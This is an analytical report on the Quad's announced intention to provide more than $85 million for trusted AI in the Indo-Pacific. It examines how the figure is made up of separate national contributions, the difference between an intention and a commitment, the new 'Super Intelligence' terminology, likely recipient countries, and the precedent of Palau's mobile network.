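# The Quad's $85 Million Plan for Trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific

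## The Quad and how it gives assistance

The Quad is an informal grouping of the United States, India, Japan and Australia. The four countries cooperate in the Indo-Pacific, the region that runs from the Indian Ocean through Southeast Asia to the Pacific islands. On 31 October 2026, their foreign ministers met in Atlanta and said they intended to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance to help countries in the region use what the ministers call trusted artificial intelligence. The leaders of the four countries took up the plan in Manila on 17 November.

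Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) calls the Quad a "diplomatic partnership". The Quad has no treaty and no common budget, so any sum the four governments announce together has to come from ministries, aid agencies or state-owned lenders in the member countries.

### From tsunami relief to leaders' summits

The four countries first worked together in December 2004, coordinating relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 228,000 people in 14 countries. According to *Two Decades of the Quad* (2024), a chronology from the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, their officials held an informal first meeting in Manila in May 2007. That September, Australia, Japan and Singapore joined Malabar, until then a naval exercise between India and the United States, and China protested. In February 2008, Australia assured China that it would leave the Quad, which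 ended the first version of the grouping.

Senior officials revived the Quad on 12 November 2017, again in Manila, when all four governments were worried about China's assertiveness in the region. Foreign ministers began to meet in September 2019. The leaders held their first summit by video on 12 March 2021 and met in person in Washington that September. Over these years the agenda expanded to include vaccines, climate, cybersecurity, undersea cables and space.

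In July 2025 the ministers tried to narrow it. In Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement from the Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in Washington* (2025), they set out four priority areas:

- maritime and transnational security
- economic prosperity and security
- critical and emerging technology
- humanitarian assistance and emergency response

The State Department issued the Atlanta text under the heading of economic prosperity and security, according to Targeted News Service, although AI would seem to belong under technology. Narrowing the agenda had limited effect. Seven months later, officials and experts from the four countries still called it "sprawling" at a closed-door meeting in Sydney, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Meeting the moment* (2026).

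By then the leaders had not met since September 2024. They had hoped to hold a summit in India in 2025, but strains between Washington and New Delhi, including disagreements over tariffs, delayed it, as the Associated Press (2026) reported. The pace picked up in 2026:

- **26 May, New Delhi.** The foreign ministers issued Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting Joint Statement* (2026). In it they welcomed Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on secure supply chains for AI.
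- **22 July, Manila.** The ministers met for about an hour alongside meetings of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-Australia-India-U.S. (Quad)* (2026) records, and issued a text on cooperation with it.
- **3 September, Delhi.** The sherpas, the senior officials who prepare the leaders' meetings, gathered, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-Australia-India-U.S. (Quad) Sherpas’ Meeting* (2026).
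- **31 October, Atlanta.** The ministers announced the AI assistance. They met shortly before the final session of a meeting of G20 foreign ministers, as reported by Shalal (2026), in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions*.
- **17 November, Manila.** The leaders held what Open Magazine's *Trump announces 4 Quad initiatives in Manila* (2026) called their first meeting in two years.

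### Four budgets behind one announcement

The Quad has no permanent staff to carry out what the ministers agree. After the May meeting, Nagaraj Naidu, a senior official in India's foreign ministry, said the lack of a formal secretariat "gives us the flexibility to do a lot of things", according to ANI's *Quad Stays as Four-Member Group, Open to Collaboration* (2026). Some of the participants in Sydney wanted a secretariat as a central point of contact, while others thought it would cost too much or take away the members' freedom to choose what they join.

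In practice a Quad scheme is mostly a set of national programmes under a shared name. For example, the cable partnership that the leaders launched in 2023 included a new Australian programme to advise governments in the region on undersea cables and a separate US programme worth $5 million, according to the White House's *Quad Leaders' Summit Fact Sheet* (2023). A year later Australia announced a cable centre of its own and set aside more than $18 million for it over four years, according to the Goulburn Post's *Australia, Quad to help bolster undersea data cables*. The figure is presumably in Australian dollars, since the newspaper is Australian.

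The Quad's current work on ports in Fiji is organized the same way. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, is supporting a framework for port development while Australia studies whether a new transshipment facility is feasible (Jha, 2026, *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)*).

A joint sum is therefore usually the total of what the four countries gave separately. After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, the ministers stated that their countries had "collectively contributed" more than $30 million in humanitarian aid. They were adding up each country's aid, not reporting payments into a Quad fund.

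A Quad total can also include money that members had already planned to spend. At their 2022 summit, the leaders gave a figure of more than $50 billion in infrastructure financing and assistance over five years. The United States Studies Centre describes this as a pledge. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet calls it a "collective effort underway", which suggests that at least part of the total came from existing programmes. Treating the $50 billion as new money would therefore probably overstate what the summit changed.

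The same caution applies to the $85 million, which the Atlanta statement did not break down by country. Each government still has to find its share in its own budget, under its own rules and timetable, so anyone tracking the money will probably have to check four sets of national accounts. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), the leaders wrote that the Quad SI Accelerator, the joint scheme for AI, is "intended to coordinate and fund efforts" in the region. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the term the joint texts use for AI.) That could mean a shared fund, which would be new for the Quad. It could equally mean that four agencies will consult each other and then pay separately. The leaders did not explain which. Pooled funding for critical minerals came up in Sydney in February, as a suggestion for the future.

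Recipients may not mind the separate channels. Participants in Sydney reported that smaller countries would rather receive training and similar help from one country than from the Quad as a bloc, and that the Quad's "branding" can be a hindrance in Southeast Asia. Some of the AI assistance could therefore arrive as a Japanese or Australian aid project without the Quad name. The drawback is that offers can be duplicated. Participants knew of cases in which a country had received four offers of the same kind of English-language training.

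How well this method delivers is disputed. In June 2026, Sanchari Ghosh, a doctoral researcher in Kolkata, argued in the Lowy Institute's *The Quad's accountability gap* that the four countries rarely follow through. Her examples include a 2024 cancer initiative that was missing from the latest ministers' statement and a vaccine partnership that "slipped out of the conversation". The vaccine example is weaker because, according to ORF, the four renamed that partnership the Quad Health Security Partnership, and DFAT still lists it among the schemes Australia is delivering, with training for public health specialists. Ghosh tracked what ministers mention, but national agencies can continue a project after ministers stop mentioning it. Still, the participants in Sydney, many of them sympathetic to the Quad, also concluded that it has struggled to deliver on many of its announcements.

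### What an AI service is made of

Assistance for AI could pay for very different things, because an AI service depends on several layers of technology, which people in the industry call the AI stack.

Suppose the health ministry of a small island state wants a chatbot that answers parents' questions about vaccinating their children. A mother types a question on her phone. The mobile network carries it to an undersea cable, which carries it to a data centre, quite possibly in another country. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power and cooling to keep them running. The ministry probably rents time on these computers from a cloud company. Their chips are designed to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once.

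The chips run the model, which turns the text of a question into the text of an answer. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer set by training it on huge amounts of text. The ministry's own team or a contractor writes the application, the software that sits on top of the model. The application adds the national vaccination schedule to the mother's question before sending it to the model, shows her the reply, and passes difficult cases to a nurse.

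Each layer can come from a different supplier in a different country, and the costs differ widely. A small team of programmers can build the application in a few months. A large data centre costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a factory for advanced chips costs billions. So $85 million could support many applications and a good deal of training, but it would pay for little data centre capacity.

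The ministers have mostly talked about the lower layers. In New Delhi they welcomed partnership across the "full technology stack", then named critical minerals, advanced manufacturing, computing, semiconductors and networks. They did not list models or applications, the layers a health ministry would notice first. The leaders' wording in Manila, about access and deployment, comes closer to covering these.

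The ministry also has to choose how to obtain its model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters, and the ministry sends each question to computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The ministry usually pays by the amount of text, and it can't stop the developer from changing the model, raising the price or ending the service.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The ministry can run its copy on its own machines, keep the parents' questions inside the country, and train the model further on the local language. The copy will keep working even if the developer later withdraws the model. But the ministry has to pay for suitable computers and for people who can maintain them. Even with an open-weight model, developers often keep the training data to themselves, and nobody can tell how the model will behave just by reading its parameters.

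### Who pays and who gets the money back

The ministers promised "technical and financial assistance", which could cover four kinds of support. These differ greatly for the health ministry.

| Kind | Who pays at first | Who bears the cost in the end | What the ministry receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | The donor government | The donor government | Money or equipment to keep |
| Technical assistance | The donor government | The donor government | Experts, training or advice |
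| Loan | The lender, for example a state development bank | The ministry's government, which repays with interest | Money to spend |
| Export credit | A bank or a state agency in the seller's country | The buyer, which repays with interest; the state agency bears the loss if it has backed the deal and the buyer defaults | Goods or services from that country |

Donors often spend technical assistance money on the salaries of their own specialists, so much of it may never reach the recipient country. But a ministry with no one who can test a chatbot for wrong medical answers may need a specialist more than cash.

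Unlike aid, export credit is meant to help a country's own companies sell abroad. A government's export credit agency lends to the foreign buyer, or promises to cover a bank's losses if the buyer fails to pay, so the exporter gets its money early.

A government could announce "$2 million in assistance" whether it offers a grant, a loan, an export credit or a loan guarantee, but the terms differ greatly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chatbot costs $2 million, including its computers and staff. With a grant, the island state repays nothing. With a loan at 2% interest, repaid in ten equal yearly instalments of principal, it also pays $220,000 in interest. With an export credit at 6% on the same schedule, the interest is $660,000, and the ministry has to buy from the lender's country. If the agency only guarantees a bank's loan and the buyer pays on time, the agency may spend almost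 nothing.

Loans also tend to be larger than grants, because the lender expects the money back. The Export-Import Bank of the United States is backing a national reserve of critical minerals with a single $10 billion loan, more than a hundred times the Quad's $85 million for AI. The other members also have state lenders, including the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, the Export-Import Bank of India and Export Finance Australia.

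In Atlanta the ministers announced that the four countries' export credit agencies would meet in Tokyo on 18 November to look for ways to cooperate. Jha reported the meeting separately from the AI assistance and did not indicate whether export credit counts towards the $85 million.

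## What the four governments announced

On 31 October the foreign ministers talked in Atlanta for about 40 minutes and issued the "Quad Joint Press Release on Economic Prosperity and Security", which the State Department published as a media note, according to Targeted News Service. 日本時事新聞's *日米豪印外相、アトランタで今年3回目の会合 AI支援に8500万ドル超の意向* (2026) reports that the English version is authoritative and that Japan's foreign ministry published a provisional translation with it. The $85 million appears in a single passage in the general first half of the release, which also covers shipping lanes and online scams. The second half describes progress in each field, such as port works in Fiji and a patrol ship's voyage from Chennai to Perth with observers from all four countries.

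### The wording in Atlanta

The ministers described AI, and initiatives such as Pax Silica, as important to future economic growth. They stated their "intention to provide" more than $85 million so that countries in the region can use trusted technology. The help is to be technical and financial, with some of it coming through the Quad SI Accelerator, Jha reported. The wording leaves most details open, including what counts as trusted.

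People who draft international texts tend to write "intend" when they want to avoid a legal duty, and "agree" or "shall" when they accept one. The four governments use noncommittal language for nearly everything, so the word "intention" mostly reflects their usual style rather than doubts about the AI money in particular. In the leaders' text from Manila, on the website of the Prime Minister of Australia, patrol aircraft "are scheduled to fly" in an exercise in 2027, new undersea cables "are intended to strengthen" regional connectivity, and the governments "plan to work together" on cybersecurity.

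The wording may still matter, because the ministers seem to have used a firmer word for a different sum. Jha reports that they welcomed a US "commitment" of $10 million for recycling critical minerals. In that case, a single government was speaking for its own budget.

"More than $85 million" sets a minimum but no maximum or time period. Spent over one year, it would fund a modest regional programme. Over five years, the period the leaders used for their infrastructure figure in 2022, it would come to $17 million a year for the whole Indo-Pacific. The figure looks like a sum of national contributions, as is usual for the Quad, since politicians who choose a number for effect tend to pick a rounder one, such as $100 million. If so, each government already knows its share. The shares may not be similar, and it isn't certain that all four countries are paying.

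The ministers also gave a single figure for "technical and financial assistance", and they did not define "access", which can be a broad term. In 2024 the U.S. Department of State described the aims of an earlier American scheme, the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, as computing, training and local datasets. Under computing it listed access to AI models, credits for computing time and other tools. If the Quad's agencies understand access in the same way, part of the $85 million could reach a ministry as credits for a cloud company's computers. The donors would then have to decide whether to count the credits at list price or at what they cost the company to honour, and the two can differ a lot.

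The phrase "including through" means the Accelerator is one of several channels for the money. The ministers named no others, so some of the money could go through an existing Japanese or Australian aid programme and still count towards the total.

### What the ministers left out

As Jha noted, the release does not list each country's contribution or include a plan for distributing the assistance. The ministers also did not name any recipients, projects or managing body for the AI money, or set any dates. They were more specific about the $10 million for minerals, which is separate from the $85 million.

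| | AI assistance | Mineral recycling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | More than $85 million | $10 million |
| Who pays | The four countries together, shares not given | The United States |
| Who receives it | The Indo-Pacific, no country named | India and ASEAN countries |
| What it is for | Access to trusted AI, no project named | Facilities that recover critical minerals from waste |
| Where it belongs | Partly the Quad SI Accelerator | The Quad's critical minerals framework of May 2026 |

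The $10 million comes from one government and pays for recycling infrastructure, so adding it to the $85 million for AI would be a mistake. Neither Jha nor 日本時事新聞 reported any overlap between the two sums.

The release also includes other work related to AI. The ministers plan to look for bottlenecks in the supply of advanced chips and AI hardware before shortages cause disruption. They also intend to choose priority countries for cooperation on mobile networks, including networks that use AI to manage their radio equipment, and to develop a pipeline of trusted 5G projects. Neither report links this work to the $85 million, but the wording would allow a government to count some of it, since mobile networks are one of the layers that AI services depend on.

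The details may be missing because of the kind of document the governments released. 日本時事新聞 lists a joint statement, a fact sheet, a statement on energy security and the minerals framework from the ministers in May, whereas the main document from Atlanta was the press release. Details of this kind tend to appear in Quad fact sheets. The 2023 fact sheet, for instance, gave the $5 million American share of the cable partnership. The press release doesn't show whether the four governments agreed on shares without publishing them or agreed on a total first and left the shares for later.

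### How an intention became a commitment

Within hours, the press began to describe the intention as a pledge. Jha's report, published at 9:13 p.m. Indian time, used the words "plans" and "intention". An hour and a half later, Deccan Chronicle published *Quad Pledges $85 Million for AI Access, Boosts Critical Minerals Cooperation* (2026). Both wordings appeared in Japan the next day. 日本時事新聞 used *ikō* ("intention") in its headline, and about an hour later Nippon.com published *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026), which also omits "more than" before the figure.

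Some journalists distinguished between an intention and a pledge, though most readers would probably not notice the difference. The summary of EconoTimes' *Quad Plans to Map Chip and AI Hardware Supply Risks* (2026) calls the AI money an "intention" and the American money for minerals a "pledge", which matches what each government had agreed to.

On 17 November the leaders met in Manila and issued their own joint press release, which gives no sum for AI. In it they "affirm the importance" of the Accelerator and credit their foreign ministers with announcing it. Their language on other schemes is noticeably warmer. They "announce" a business forum and closer cooperation on cybersecurity, and they are "proud to welcome" a maritime surveillance scheme. They use the word "commit" twice, for safe shipping routes and for work against terrorism, but not for the AI money.

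At the summit, Donald Trump cited a "funding commitment" of more than $85 million, according to EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026), though the phrase may be the reporter's paraphrase. The ministers had described the sum as an intention in their text 17 days earlier, and nothing in the leaders' text makes it a commitment. Trump's remark does show that the White House had not dropped the figure.

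The governments did not report any spending in either joint text. The leaders' description of the Accelerator as "intended to coordinate and fund" states only a purpose, but it makes it easier to conclude that the Quad is spending $85 million on AI.

Repetition can also make the plan look larger than it is. Open Magazine reported that Trump "unveiled" four initiatives in Manila, with AI among their subjects. Someone tallying Quad promises from news reports could easily count the Accelerator twice, once for Atlanta and once for Manila.

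### The stages of public money

Public money passes through several stages before it reaches anyone, and a plan can stall at any of them, so it matters whether the $85 million is an intention or a commitment.

| Stage | What the government does | What an outsider can look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention | States that it means to provide money | A speech or joint text |
| Commitment | Sets money aside in writing for a purpose and a recipient | A budget line or an aid agreement |
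| Legal obligation | Signs a contract or grant that it has to honour | A published award |
| Payment | Transfers the money, often in instalments | Agency accounts |

Governments don't all define these words the same way. The OECD, which collects aid figures from the United States, Japan and Australia, counts a commitment only if the donor has put it in writing and has the funds to back it. India is not an OECD member and keeps its own accounts. In American budget language, an "obligation" is a binding duty to pay, such as one created by a signed grant agreement.

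In the United States, Congress has to approve money before an agency can spend it, and careful officials include this condition when they announce funding. In 2024, for example, the U.S. Department of State announced that it "intends to provide" $10 million in AI assistance, "subject to the availability of funds". The press reports from Atlanta don't mention this condition, but it applies to any new American money.

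American support for quantum computing in 2026 shows how long it can take to get from an announcement to full payment, even when the government knows whom it wants to pay. On 21 May the Department of Commerce (2026) announced nine signed letters of intent to provide $2.013 billion to quantum companies under a law that subsidizes the American chip industry. By September three companies (D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum) had signed awards of $100 million each. *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that they had given the department shares worth the full amount at signing, while about half of the cash, roughly $150 million in total, depended on milestones they still had to reach.

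Those were subsidies to domestic companies, and foreign aid follows different rules. The steps come in much the same order, though, and the Quad plan is at an earlier step than the quantum money was in May. A letter of intent goes to a particular company, but the Quad's ministers have not named a recipient, and nobody can sign a grant agreement without one.

Judging by the two joint texts, the $85 million as a whole is only an intention. Trump called it a "commitment", but a remark at a summit doesn't set money aside in any of the four budgets.

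If the governments counted existing programmes, as they seem to have done in 2022, some of the money could already be under contract or even spent. The ministers' phrase "intend to provide" allows for this, since it could describe funding for the remaining years of a project that a government began in 2025.

The plan will not become firm on a single date, because the four governments' budget years start at different times. The American budget year starts on 1 October, the Australian on 1 July, and the Indian and Japanese on 1 April. A government that has no room for its share in the current budget would normally have to wait for the next one, which for India and Japan means April 2027. Japan could move sooner because it often passes a supplementary budget during the year.

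### What the Accelerator is for

Judging by its stated purposes, the Quad's Accelerator appears to be a way of organizing aid. The name doesn't make this clear, because in the technology business an "accelerator" can be a programme that gives young companies money and advice for a few months, and "AI accelerator" is a common name for a chip that runs AI models.

Those purposes come from one sentence in the Manila text, where the leaders wrote that the Accelerator should support access to trusted AI, its deployment, and technical assistance. For the island health ministry that wants a chatbot for parents, access might mean a subscription to a model or time on a cloud company's computers. Deployment would mean putting the chatbot into daily use, with the national vaccination schedule loaded and nurses ready to take the difficult cases. Technical assistance could be a specialist who tests the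 chatbot's answers before parents see them.

The emphasis has shifted slightly since Atlanta, where the ministers wrote of "technical and financial assistance" for access. The leaders kept the technical assistance, added deployment, and left out "financial", although the Accelerator is supposed to "fund" efforts. This difference between two sentences from separate meetings is weak evidence of a retreat from financial aid, and it is at least as likely that the drafters were trying to be brief.

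The Accelerator has no published budget of its own. The ministers plan to provide the $85 million "including through" it, so its share could be $5 million or $80 million. Calling it an $85 million accelerator therefore goes beyond what the governments wrote. EconoTimes more accurately described the Accelerator in its headline as "linked to" the aid plan.

A government that wants help also has no obvious place to apply. Neither the leaders' text nor the detailed reports from Atlanta mention a lead agency, an office, a call for proposals or conditions for the Accelerator. The minerals work was more orderly. The four governments published a framework in May, and by October they could report joint work on recovering minerals from electronic waste and scrap, along with the American $10 million. They began the AI plan with a name and a funding total. The leaders gave a rough date for their business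 forum, early 2027, but none for the Accelerator.

### "Super Intelligence" and its footnote

The "SI" in the Accelerator's name is new. Less than a year earlier, American-led texts on the same subjects used the ordinary term, "AI". *The Pax Silica Declaration* (2025), which the United States and six other countries signed in Washington on 12 December 2025 to found Pax Silica, refers to "artificial intelligence (AI)" in the copy published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Quad unveils new push on critical minerals ai energy security*, an ANI report carried in The Tribune, lists artificial intelligence among the technologies in the statement from the Quad ministers' meeting in New Delhi on 26 May 2026. In June, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, still spoke of goods that "power the AI economy", according to The National's *At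 the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

By 31 October the Quad text used "Super Intelligence". The switch in these documents therefore happened between late June and the end of October 2026, although individual American officials may have used the term earlier.

The term spread quickly after that. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including the other three Quad members, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology. In a press release, the State Department described the declaration's purpose as securing "SI supply chains", according to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026). The leaders used the term in Manila two days later. The change is incomplete even in Washington. The White House website's menu lists "Lead the World in SI" among the president's top priorities, but further down it links to "AI.Gov".

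The joint texts give no reason for the new name, but they include a footnote, which in the Manila version reads, "In Australia, India, and Japan, 'Super Intelligence' refers to 'artificial intelligence.'" People in those countries say "AI" like everyone else, so the footnote probably means that the three governments accept the term in a joint text on the understanding that it refers to AI. 日本時事新聞 similarly read the footnote as an open acknowledgement that the United States and its partners use different terms.

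The three governments probably wanted the footnote because of what "superintelligence" (usually one word) means to researchers, though this is an inference. They use the term for something much more specific than AI, a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965 and argued that it could design still better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Much of the debate since then has been about whether people could keep such a system under control, and whether anyone should build it. To a reader who knows this debate, a government that promised to spread superintelligence across the Indo-Pacific would be taking a side in it.

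In its provisional translation, Japan's foreign ministry wrote "AI (SI (*chō-chinō*))". *Chō-chinō* literally means "super-intelligence" and is also a common Japanese word for superintelligence as researchers use the term. Without "AI", a Japanese reader would have thought the release was about a different subject.

Most reporters who covered Atlanta changed "super intelligence" back to "AI", which is why the headlines mention AI. Coverage that kept the original term was confusing. The Hitavada, an Indian newspaper, reported in its headline that ten countries had signed a deal for "super intelligence supply chains", and its opening paragraphs used the term without explaining that it means AI.

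The footnote defines "Super Intelligence" only for Australia, India and Japan; the United States gave no definition. This probably matters little for the assistance plan, which is about access and deployment. A ministry can only deploy technology that exists, so American officials presumably also mean the AI now on the market.

Searching American records for "artificial intelligence" alone could miss some of the plan's spending, because American agencies may use "SI", "Super Intelligence" or "AI", depending on which office writes the document and when. Australia, India and Japan will presumably record their shares under "AI" or "artificial intelligence".

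## Who could receive the money and what it could buy

By early December 2026, none of the four governments had publicly named a country that would receive the AI money or a project it would pay for. The Atlanta text left both out, and EconoTimes reported the day after the Manila summit that the plan still had no project list. Any list of likely recipients is therefore a guess based on the Quad's earlier projects and its other plans for 2026.

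### Likely recipients

The best candidates are countries where the Quad already has a digital project. Palau, an island state of about 18,000 people east of the Philippines, is building a mobile network with Quad support. In July 2025 the Quad's foreign ministers said they would use the lessons from Palau and "consider future deployments", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *2025 Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2025). Tuvalu is a possible next country. In September 2024 the Quad's leaders wanted to explore helping its national telecoms company prepare for 5G, according to the summit fact sheet on the Indian prime minister's website (PM India, 2024).

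The Philippines is another candidate because it hosts the Asia Open RAN Academy, a training scheme that the United States and Japan support. Open RAN (open radio access network) is a way of building the radio part of a mobile network with equipment from several makers instead of one. The American cloud agreements with the Philippines and Malaysia belong to a separate programme, but they make both countries slightly more likely recipients.

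These projects are mostly about networks, so they are only moderate evidence about AI. But aid agencies find it easier to add work in a country where they already have contacts, contracts and a partner that can handle the money.

According to Jha, the ministers plan to choose priority countries for cooperation on mobile networks, including Open RAN. That list may be a better clue to who could receive the money. Donors would have good reason to offer AI help in the same countries, because an AI service is of little use to people without a connection. But the ministers had not published the list by early December, and they did not link it to the $85 million.

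Fiji is a weaker candidate than its place in Quad documents suggests. In May 2026 the ministers announced port work with Fiji's government, and in October they named the ports as Suva, Lautoka and Rokobili. ORF America's *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement* describes Fiji as a strategically important place where the four countries have complementary capabilities, which could also help an AI project. But in June, Siow (2026), in *Quad’s proposed port project in Fiji risks being ‘another empty promise’*, reported analysts' doubts about the Quad's commitment, and the work reported in October consisted of a planning framework and a feasibility study.

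There is even less evidence for Southeast Asia as a whole. When the ministers met in Manila in July 2026, they listed critical and emerging technologies among the priorities they share with ASEAN, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Joint Press Release on Cooperation with ASEAN by the Quad Foreign Ministers* (2026). They mentioned no money, project or individual country. The "shared priorities" are also the four the Quad chose for itself a year earlier, so the list is weak evidence of what ASEAN governments asked for.

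South Asian countries such as Bangladesh and Sri Lanka could also qualify, since they would fit the Quad's usual meaning of "Indo-Pacific" as much as Vietnam or Samoa would. The Quad has provided more than 2,000 infrastructure fellowships across the Pacific, Southeast Asia and South Asia, and in 2024 the United States planned to work with Indian institutions to extend Open RAN training to South Asia.

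The fellowships are more useful as evidence of what the Quad can deliver. The leaders announced 1,800 of them in May 2023. By July 2024 the four governments had raised the target to more than 2,200 and provided 720, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting Joint Statement, Tokyo* (2024). Two months later they reported well over 1,300, which suggests either a large intake that summer or a change in how they counted. By October 2026 the total had passed 2,000, close to the target almost three and a half years after the first announcement. This is a better record than Ghosh's article for the Lowy Institute would lead readers to expect, and it suggests the Quad is more reliable when it funds many individual fellowships than when it takes on a port.

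### Palau's network

The closest precedent for the AI plan is the Quad's promise of trusted technology to Palau, a small country. The partners have published enough to trace most of what happened after that promise.

The White House and the Quad leaders announced the project just before their summit on 20 May 2023. On 21 June, the US Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) signed a grant with the Palau National Communications Corporation (PNCC), the national operator, to pay for data, designs and detailed plans. USTDA invited American companies to bid for this advisory work, and an American firm, Widelity, helped PNCC design the tender and compare the offers, according to PNCC (2026).

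By September 2024 the Quad had committed about $20 million to the project. PNCC announced its suppliers in February 2026, 33 months after the project was announced, when construction was already under way. It expects the network to be fully operational by the end of March 2027, which would bring the total to 46 months.

The amount each country paid is only partly public. PNCC lists the US Treasury's Capital Projects Fund, the US Department of the Interior and the Australian Department of Home Affairs as funding sources, but gives no amounts. Japan and India are not listed, although PNCC describes the Quad's members as sponsors of the project, and diplomats from both countries attended the signing in 2023. The two countries may have contributed in other ways, such as through expertise or early trials.

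The Australian share is hard to find even in Australia's aid figures. DFAT's *Development Cooperation Factsheet* (2025) for Palau lists aid from government departments other than DFAT as zero for 2023–24 and gives no amount for the next two years. Home Affairs may have paid in a different year, or its money may not count as aid. The $85 million is likely to be similarly hard to trace through the national accounts.

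The money is paying for a nationwide 4G and 5G network to replace the existing one. Nokia, a Finnish company, supplies both the core, which manages calls and data, and the radio equipment. Three American companies have smaller parts:

- Dell provides servers and storage.
- LotusFlare provides the software through which customers manage their accounts.
- Groundhog provides tools that find faults in the network.

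USTDA's *Palau Selects Trusted U.S. Digital Technology Providers* calls this the first commercial deployment of Open RAN equipment in the Pacific islands. PNCC more cautiously describes a "pragmatic approach to Open RAN principles". Since Nokia supplies the whole radio network, Palau seems to have combined equipment from different makers less than the original idea implied.

Palau had 17,727 people in 2023, so $20 million comes to about $1,130 per person. The mobile network also depends on other projects. Australia, Japan and the United States financed a second undersea cable for the country that cost about $30 million, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Australia partnering with Japan and the United States*. Guam Business Magazine reported that the US Department of Agriculture awarded PNCC $35 million to connect homes and businesses with fibre.

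The network, the cable and the fibre together come to about $85 million, the same sum the Quad has announced for AI in the entire Indo-Pacific.

Australia's infrastructure fund for the Pacific (AIFFP) put A$14.8 million into Palau's submarine cable. AIFFP's *Palau submarine cable branch system project* shows that A$12.6 million of this, or 85%, was in loans. The loans have interest rates of 1.836% and 2.55%, and Palau has up to 19 years to repay them. The "financial assistance" in the AI plan could include loans on similarly generous terms.

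### What the four governments already fund

Australia has the largest published figure, and nearly all of it is for cables. It has committed more than A$450 million (US$299 million) to undersea connections for the Pacific and Timor-Leste, according to SubTel Forum. Australia and the United States also set aside US$65 million for cables that will serve nine countries, including Kiribati, Tuvalu and Vanuatu, according to iTnews' *Australia puts $37m into Hawaiki Nui cable system*. The two figures may overlap. In Manila, the leaders welcomed Australia's plan to extend its cable work to electricity.

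The American help listed in the Quad's 2024 fact sheet is mainly training. The United States had by then provided more than 1,300 training places for telecoms officials and executives from 25 countries, and it planned to spend another $3.4 million on the programme. It also planned to spend more than $7 million on expanding the Open RAN academy, on top of an initial $8 million pledged with Japan. The State Department's $10 million for AI assistance, announced the same year, was closer in purpose to the new plan, though not specific to the Indo-Pacific. All these sums date from the Biden administration. The Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, in 2025, so some programmes may have shrunk or ended.

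Japan shares the cost of the Open RAN academy, helped finance Palau's cable, and planned to help Nauru and Kiribati manage a cable of their own. It has also promoted Open RAN in the South Pacific as a low-cost option, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Japan to support telecom infrastructure in South Pacific using Open RAN technology*. The Quad's fact sheets don't give a separate figure for Japan's contribution to any of this work.

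India mainly offers education and expertise. It has launched scholarships for fifty students from the region to take four-year engineering degrees at Indian public institutions, and it commissioned a study of how to expand cable repair. India's cash contributions to Quad schemes can be small. In 2024, for example, it committed $2 million to solar projects across Fiji, Comoros, Madagascar and Seychelles.

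AI-ENGAGE, which supports research on AI and robotics for farming, is the only substantial AI programme that the four countries run together. Their leaders announced it in May 2023 and offered more than $7.5 million for joint research in September 2024. By May 2026 the four countries had announced awards of just over $6 million for six projects, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Factsheet* (2026). The awards, which average about $1 million per project, therefore came up to three years after the programme was announced. Much of the money probably goes to researchers in the Quad countries, since their own science agencies run the scheme, although the tools are meant for farmers across the region.

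Each government also has bilateral programmes that don't appear in Quad documents, so these sums understate what the four spend on digital aid.

### Is the $85 million new money?

The governments have not said whether the money is new, but adding up the older programmes shows how much they could have relabelled.

The Quad's documents list very little AI funding that could be relabelled as part of the $85 million. AI-ENGAGE accounts for about $6 million, and a biology project that uses AI had an initial $2 million. Adding the Open RAN academy ($15 million), the extra cable training ($3.4 million) and Palau's network ($20 million) brings the total to about $46 million. Some of this money was for work that the agencies must have finished by now. To reach $85 million, they would need new funds or national programmes from outside the Quad's lists.

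The four Quad governments could exceed $85 million without committing any new money if they counted any secure digital infrastructure, including undersea cables, as "trusted technology." They used that broad phrase in Atlanta and have not published a list of what it covers. In September 2024 they reported that they had committed more than $140 million to Pacific cables since their May 2023 summit.

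The Quad has often added up existing work in this way. In the May 2026 fact sheet, the ministers put their "combined efforts" on energy technology at more than $25 million and their training and tools for health emergencies at more than $50 million. The Atlanta wording refers to future work but could also include existing programmes.

The network in Palau shows how a Quad project can mix old and new money. Congress created the Capital Projects Fund in the pandemic relief law of March 2021, more than two years before the Quad announced the network. At least part of the Quad's $20 million therefore seems to have come from a fund that Washington had set up for another reason. This did not hurt Palau, which is getting the network either way, but the Quad did not necessarily add that part of the money.

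On this evidence, the $85 million is most likely a mix of new spending and existing programmes that agencies can describe as AI. A list of projects with start dates would settle the question, because any project that began before 31 October 2026 would include at least some existing spending.

### How far $85 million goes

If the four governments split the $85 million evenly among the 11 ASEAN members and 14 Pacific island states, each country would receive $3.4 million, or $680,000 a year over five years.

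The donors will presumably pick a few countries or pay for things that many countries can share. An even split among the 25 countries, which nobody has proposed, would be odd because Palau would get about $190 per resident while Indonesia, with roughly 285 million people, would get just over one cent. Dividing the money by population would give everyone about 12 cents, and Palau's whole share would be roughly $2,000.

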